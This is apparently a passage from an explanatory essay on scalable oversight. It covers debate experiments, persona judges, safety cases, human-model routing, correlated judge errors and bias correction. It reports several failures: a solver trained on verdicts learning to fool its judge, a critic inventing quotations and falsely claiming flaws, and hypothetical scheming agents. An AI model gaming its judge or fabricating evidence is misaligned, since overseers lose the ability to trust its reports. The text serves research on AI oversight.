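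These debaters also had not been trained to win. The researchers only told GPT-4o to persuade the judge, and Irving and Askell had warned that honest debaters might beat unpractised liars but still lose to practised ones.

### Personas that made the judge more accurate

The researchers then used GPT-4o as the judge. In one version, they gave it the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant and told it to judge as that person. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The debaters could tailor their arguments to the persona, but this hardly mattered, since the judges were still right 77.3% of the time when the persona was hidden from the debaters.

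The AI judges with personas gained their extra 8 points by being right where people were wrong. The plain AI judge was already as accurate as people, so a perfect imitation of the participants would have stayed at about 70%. The gain therefore doesn't show that an AI judge improves by becoming more like a person.

The agreement rates also suggest, as a rough estimate, that adding the persona reduced the overlap between the model's errors and people's. In debates, the plain judge gave the same verdict as the human participant 67.9% of the time, and the judge with that participant's persona did so 66.1% of the time. A more accurate judge should agree with people somewhat more often, because the judge and the person will both be right on more claims. If the judges' errors were unrelated to people's, the plain judge would agree with people on about 58% of claims and the judge with a persona on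 about 61%. The actual rates were higher by about 10 points and 5 points, respectively.

Giving GPT-4o the sceptics' personas did not help it predict their judgments in debates. Its agreement with the sceptics was 70.4% without personas and 64.8% with personas, though a difference of this size could be chance. In consultancies, however, personas raised its agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%.

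Nobody knows why the personas improved accuracy. Fixed beliefs may have made the model less likely to side with whichever debater sounded better, or the longer instructions may have made it more careful. The researchers could test these explanations by giving the judge irrelevant personal details, or one participant's beliefs with another's background. Until someone does, the result supports using personas on this kind of question with this old model, but it is weak evidence that making a judge more human-like helps in general. It also doesn't show whether the more accurate judge still has particular human biases, such as being swayed by an arbitrary sum.

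### Checking a system that is usually right

The consultant in the COVID-19 experiment was wrong half the time, much more often than most AI systems people use. The published results are enough to estimate how people would do with a more accurate one. People were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If they reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 75% of the time, they would be right in 0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 37, or about 72%, of sessions, slightly better than the 70.1% they achieved with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

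A consultant that is wrong half the time is a fair test if the worry is an AI that sets out to mislead. But an AI that is usually right poses a different danger, because people have good reason to trust it. Recchia and colleagues studied this in an experiment presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants gave an initial probability for each answer, read an answer from GPT-4, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Recchia's team told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

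Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Someone who accepted every answer from the AI would have been right 75% of the time.

Researching the AI's answer made participants more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many participants treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it, which is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a person starts with 75% confidence and would discover the flaw in 40% of wrong answers. After a search that finds nothing, their confidence should rise to 83% (0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6)). But across all wrong answers, their confidence should average only 50%, because it drops to zero whenever they find the flaw. Participants' confidence in wrong answers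 should therefore have fallen on average instead of rising.

Recchia and his co-authors call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. GPT-4's help did little to counter it. Experts thought only 39% of the questions it suggested about the wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

A debater whose job is to find the flaw might do better than a list of questions. Recchia and colleagues tested only a single round of arguments, in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, an even older model. People who could chat with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. The researchers knew of no published experiment in which human judges using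 any oversight method had done better than simply accepting the answer that a leading model believed.

Judges may have this bias before a debate begins. If they know which side is defending the answer the AI would normally give, they may favour that side because the AI is usually right. It is easy to hide which side that is in a debate between two assigned answers, but harder when one system writes a solution and another criticises it, as in Google DeepMind's experiment.

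### Training on the judge's verdict

Training a debater on a judge's verdicts strongly rewards it for finding the judge's weaknesses, which a debater merely instructed to be persuasive may miss. In an encouraging early result, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with debaters trained to win than with the same models before that training. Training consultants to persuade brought no such improvement.

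But the debaters may not have achieved this by refuting each other. Judges did almost as well when they heard two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters did not really rebut each other, or the judges gained little from the rebuttals. If a judge benefits mainly from hearing information on both sides, debate will do less to correct a bias that persists after the judge has all the relevant information.

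Kenton and colleagues trained much more capable models at Google DeepMind in 2026. In their maths experiment, the solver trained on the judge's verdict alone learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%. In the debate version, a critic read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic received the share of the reward that the solver did not. The same model played both solver and critic, under different instructions.

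With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. The gain of 2 points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. Kenton and his co-authors consider this more important, because on a task without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also stayed about the same, whereas it fell steadily when the solver trained alone.

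The judge could solve only about 67% of these problems itself, so the solver it helped to train was clearly better than it was. To see how far this could go, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. Adding the critic improved the weakened judge's verdicts, and letting the solver reply to the critic improved them further, although the reply had brought no benefit with the normal judge. With the reply, the weakened judge produced a solver almost as accurate as the one the normal judge produced without the reply.

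Even the weakened judge benefited from debate, so this is not the sharp threshold that Irving and Askell imagined. Elasky and colleagues also found that debate made the choice of judge less important, though they had not trained their debaters to win. When they changed the judge's size and instructions, its score under debate varied by only about ±0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score under consultancy depended more on both.

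### What the critic learned

In the DeepMind experiment, the critic learned to exploit the judge too. The team instructed it to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. It usefully pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, used bold type and capital letters, and declared that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

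The critic may exaggerate in this design because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer after training, so the critic matters only through its effect on the judge. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a lawyer who argues the strongest possible case, true or not. But the judge often believed bad arguments. Accuracy collapsed in the early runs, before the team limited the critic's word count. Even afterwards, a critic limited to 150 words became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The weakened judge was especially easy to fool, and with that judge the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

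The word limit works because the team knew that this judge favoured long objections, but it can also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. A developer who wants to protect a judge from its other biases would have to discover each one and find a restriction that does less harm than the bias.

Another of the team's experiments suggests why debate recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers used the answer key to train a critic to decide whether solutions were correct, and it became good at this. They then rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. Its ability to persuade the judge improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or its votes were too noisy to learn from. A debater that can recognise the right answer may therefore still fail to correct a judge with a firm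 bias.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

When a person judges a few hundred answers, a small bias does little damage. Suppose a confident closing sentence appears in 1% of an AI system's answers and makes the judge wrongly approve 5% of those. The bias then causes one mistake in every 2,000 verdicts, and an audit would probably miss it.

Training makes the sentence more common because answers that contain it receive slightly more reward. In a simple model, each training step multiplies the odds that the system uses the sentence by 1.05, so the share of answers with it rises from 1% to 50% after about 94 steps and to 99% after about 188. By then, the sentence causes about one mistake in every 20 verdicts. If the advantage were half as large, with the odds growing by a factor of 1.025 per step, the same change would take about twice as many steps, so a smaller bias delays the result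 but doesn't prevent it if training continues for long enough.

Noise does not have this effect. If the judge's random errors sometimes favour answers with the sentence and sometimes answers without it, the changes cancel out over many steps.

A critic can reverse the process if its objections make the sentence a disadvantage. If the odds of the system using the sentence shrink by 5% at each step, the sentence disappears. But if the critic only persuades the judge to give half as much credit for the sentence, the system will still learn to use it. The long-run outcome depends on whether the sentence still helps after the judge has heard the objection, which is another way to think about Irving and Askell's threshold.

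Real training is more complicated, since a developer can stop early or penalise large changes, and the system may find better ways to earn reward. But in every set-up the DeepMind team tried, a solver that trained alone on the judge's verdict learned to exploit the judge. The team suspects that a strongly trained system will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. That would include a model that imitates people perfectly, and people who never change how they judge.

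Bowkis and colleagues see the same danger when AI agents do safety research and people review it. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones, which would make a reviewer's experience with human colleagues less useful.

### The human error a safety case allows

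A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The sketch describes what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep such an agent honest.

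The argument starts from an imaginary procedure, impractical to run, that would generate every possible argument and counterargument about a question and have simulated human judges assess each line of debate. Buhl and her co-authors assume that this procedure would usually give the right answer. A real debate follows only one line but should reach the same verdict if both debaters play well. If the judges are systematically wrong, however, the full procedure can give a wrong answer, and a debate that matches it will give the same wrong answer.

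The sketch assumes that random errors will cancel out during training. For systematic errors, it requires limits on both how far people's judgments depart from the truth and how far the simulated judge departs from people, so a close match between the simulated judge and people is not enough. If people are systematically wrong on at most 3% of questions and the simulated judge differs from them on at most 2%, the simulated judge is wrong on at most 5%.

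Buhl and her co-authors suggest measuring human error in trial debates. On maths questions, researchers can compare people's verdicts with the right answers, but people may make different errors on other subjects. Where no answers exist, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Nobody has worked out how much systematic error would be acceptable. The simulated judge could also deliberately misrepresent people's judgments, perhaps to help the system in training. Buhl and her co-authors expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure and do not think current techniques can support the whole argument.

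The sketch makes the problem easier by excluding questions that involve value judgments. It expects moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research, though errors of reasoning would remain. Whether a piece of code contains a bug is clearly a question within these limits, but the worth of a research proposal may not be. The sketch acknowledges that good taste in research may be hard to defend step by step.

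*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that a low human error rate may offer little protection, because the rate depends on which questions people are asked. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily face. If debaters learn to steer every debate towards an unusual 2% of questions that includes all the ones people get wrong, people will be wrong half the time.

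The post proposes letting the critic overrule people's answers on a small share of questions, no larger than the share people are assumed to get wrong. The critic could, for example, replace valuations that an arbitrary sum might have influenced. The other debater would then win only with an argument that still holds after these changes. A commenter objected that a critic could defeat a true claim by using all its changes on the few questions that matter to one debate. They also asked how anyone could measure the share of wrong answers without knowing the right ones.

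The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, a developer could raise the critic's allowance until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The allowance would then depend on how much interference the system can tolerate and still be useful, which may be more or less than people's actual error rate.

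## Dividing the verdicts between people and models

A developer can send some cases to people and the rest to a model, have a model help people decide, or let the model decide and correct its scores with a few human verdicts. Each arrangement saves human time and works better when people and models tend to make different mistakes.

### Sending each case to a person or a model

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing by confidence on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users and asked whether each was accurate. The procedure had four steps:

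1. An AI fact-checker splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict.
2. It does this 50 times. After the developer discards badly formatted attempts, the most common verdict counts, and the share of attempts that reached it is the AI's confidence.
3. If the confidence is above 62%, the AI's verdict stands.
4. Otherwise, several people research the sentence, and their majority verdict replaces the AI's.

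The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and the human majority 80.6%. Routing the AI's low-confidence sentences to people raised accuracy to 89.3%. People judged 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, and on those the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. An advantage of 10.8 points on 15% of the sentences adds 1.6 points overall. People improved the result despite being less accurate on average, because the AI's low confidence identified sentences on which they did better. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

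Broader tests have been less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor way to choose which questions to send to people.

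*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compared people with Claude Sonnet on 3,957 safety-related questions. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Always knowing which of the two to believe would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and judges, routing questions between judges was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better judge alone, even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight.

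A model's confidence also does not reliably reveal a bias it learned from its labels. In the used-car example, a model trained on the majority verdicts of five raters gives a low-value car with a high asking price a 68% chance of being "high". With a 62% confidence threshold, the model would decide this case itself. Its confidence would look accurate when checked against human majority verdicts, because 68% of those are also "high". Sending the car to one human rater would not help much, because a single rater wrongly judges it "high" 60% of the time.

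### Two judges with the same blind spot

Suppose a person rates 100 research proposals "high" or "low" and gets 20 wrong. A model also rates them. When the two agree, their rating is final, and when they disagree, an expert gives the correct rating. The table compares three models that could check the person's ratings.

| Model | Its own errors | Cases for the expert | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
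| Makes errors unrelated to the person's | 20 | 32 | 4 |
| Has learned the person's bias | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Is less accurate, with unrelated errors | 30 | 38 | 6 |

The model that has learned the person's bias removes only two of the 20 errors, because it makes the other 18 itself. The less accurate model is a much better check, although it takes more of the expert's time. A developer who has a model check the raters it learned from may therefore see few disagreements and wrongly conclude that the raters are reliable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect, in which a person treats an AI's agreement as independent confirmation and counts the same evidence twice.

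Researchers measure the overlap with a correlation that is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they err on the same cases. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the correlation was 0.41 between people and models but 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a larger difference when people and four models tried to detect AI-generated images presented as legal evidence. The correlations were 0.26–0.34 between people and models but 0.66–0.84 between models. On these tasks, a person was a more useful second judge for a model than another model of similar accuracy would be. But these figures cover errors of every kind, so a person and a model could still share a particular bias, such as anchoring.

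Developers cannot easily instruct a model to make different mistakes from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts that told models to predict and correct human errors, argue against the human view, or use other information. The researchers wanted the models' errors to run opposite to people's, which is more than a useful check requires. They succeeded in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

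### Helping the person decide

AI assistance can make a person's errors more like the AI's. Jain and colleagues studied this on the 280 sentences their fact-checker was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups, gave one group no help and showed the others different parts of the AI's work. The table gives individual accuracy for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other published figures.

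| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Only the search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. But raters who saw them were still wrong in about a fifth of the cases where the AI was right, so they also ignored useful help. A bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from trusting the AI too much.

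One group saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. The group's accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from that of raters with no help. These raters had twice as much text to read as any other group, and may have ignored it. The AI had also not been trained to argue both sides.

When people with access to the quotations judged the uncertain sentences, the whole procedure's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because the team had opened that experiment to raters from earlier rounds. In a later round, unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing these practised raters the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still helps.

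Help from a model can make people worse at catching its errors while barely changing their overall accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people who saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet were right 61.7% of the time, close to the 62.5% they achieved alone. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so the share of all questions on which people could correct Sonnet fell from about 13% to 7%. They also recognised 81.2% of AI agents' unsafe plans, down from 89.7%. This was not a controlled experiment, so the assistance may not account for the whole change.

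People can give their verdict before they see the AI's, which Jain and colleagues list as one way to reduce blind trust. This also gives the developer an independent verdict to compare with the AI's. Answering first may not keep later verdicts independent, though, because participants in Glickman and Sharot's study drifted towards the network's answers despite doing this.

### Panels of several models

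If human time is too scarce, a developer can ask several models to vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, now mostly outdated, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges who would give equally precise information is:

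effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The 9.1% may be too low, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and the models may share some of those people's errors.

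Using better models from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. With an error correlation of 0.56, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes generally become more similar as the models become more capable.

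The errors of leading models had little in common with those of small open models. A panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. But more independent votes help only if they are accurate enough. The mixed panel was less accurate than GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok voting together on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

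Panels can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it performed better than any of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

Letting the judges talk to each other can make their verdicts less consistent. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model judge two answers and a critic challenge the verdict. When the answers swapped places, one judge working alone kept its verdict 77% of the time, but only 59% of the time after a round with the critic. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree, which may have made the verdicts less stable in general. A separate model that read several independent verdicts and then wrote its own resisted bias better.

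Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same overlap when AI agents both produce the evidence and judge it. Copies of an agent share weights and training data, and agents trained with the same reward model inherit its systematic biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and everyone involved may rely on the same assumptions. In their example, an agent writes ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing its own goal.

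Such papers could be very misleading if they share a false assumption. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% at first, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would lower the chance to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%). A reviewer could check every paper carefully and still underestimate the risk fiftyfold, especially if they hold the same assumption.

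### Correcting a model's scores with human labels

A developer can also accept that a judge is biased, measure the bias on a small set of cases that people have labelled, and subtract it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) takes this approach. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula, which in words is:

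corrected score = judge's average on all cases − (judge's average − people's average on the labelled cases)

Suppose an AI judge approves 70% of 10,000 answers. People label another 200, chosen at random, and approve 60% of them, while the judge approves 72% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is 12 points too high, so the corrected figure is 58%. If people and the judge disagree on 16% of the labelled answers, the 95% margin of error is about 5.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.8 points, and a developer would need about 320 human labels to match the corrected estimate's margin.

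Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and others that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, such a correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. With very few labels, the correction can do worse than the labels alone, so the software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study at the National University of Singapore, used a more elaborate correction. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

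Such a judge can look accurate because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. If 90% of a model's feedback is valid, a judge that accepts 96% of valid and 75% of invalid feedback will approve 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 75, or 93.9%, of it. Someone who knows the two acceptance rates can work backwards from 93.9% to 90%. But this estimate is sensitive to those rates. If the judge actually accepted 80% of invalid feedback, the same 93.9% would mean that only about 87% was valid.

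The 14 judges each assessed 14 models, which gave the Singapore team 196 approval rates. From these, the team estimated 42 unknowns together: each model's true share of valid feedback and each judge's two rates. It searched for values that explained the approval rates while staying close to the human labels where these existed.

| Method | Largest error in a model's share of valid feedback |
|---|---|
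| Single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority of 14 judges | 14.8 points |
| Majority, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Invalid if at least four judges object | 2.8 points |
| Correction without human labels | 15.8 points |
| Correction with five human-labelled sets | 1.2 points |

The correction performed badly without the human labels. With them, its error of 1.2 points may make the method look better than it is. Labels came from only six models, so fitting on five left one for the test, and each test gave a single error rather than the largest of several. The 1.2 points is the average over the six possible choices of test model, whereas the 2.8 points for the four-judge rule appears to be the worst of six results. The correction also assumes that a judge's two rates stay the same whichever model it judges, but they may change when a developer trains a system against the judge.

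These errors concern each model's overall share, not individual verdicts. All 14 judges missed the same items, about a quarter of the invalid feedback, so no vote could have identified them. The correction can estimate the amount of invalid feedback but can't show which items are invalid. That is enough to choose between two models, but reinforcement learning requires identifying which answers to reward. Subtracting 12 points from every answer's score would leave their order unchanged, so the system would learn the same tricks.

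### Who audits the auditors

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose 50 of 100 research proposals deserve "high", but people give that rating to 60 because of the arbitrary sums attached to them. The correction would lower the figure to 60 for an AI judge that rates 65 proposals "high", and raise it to 60 for one that correctly rates 50 "high". A correction fitted to human labels can therefore remove the difference between the judge and people, but not the errors in the labels themselves.

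The evidence for the other arrangements has a similar dependence. In Jain and colleagues' work at DeepMind, three trained raters per sentence produced the answer key. They were more careful than the raters being assessed, but if both groups trusted the same unreliable websites, comparing their answers would not reveal the problem, and neither would adding another team of auditors with the same habits.

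Developers can test auditors by planting errors in a set of verdicts. Suppose they plant 50 and the auditors find 40, or 80%. If the auditors also find 20 real errors, about five more probably remain. This estimate is reliable only if real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, and the errors that survive training are likely to be harder.

Another option is to use evidence that does not come from a similar judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on tasks that experts can check, and testing agents on finished research whose results appeared after the agents' training cutoff. A used car's sale price is also such evidence, but Jain and colleagues at DeepMind think there may already be no good way to get an answer key for moral reasoning questions.
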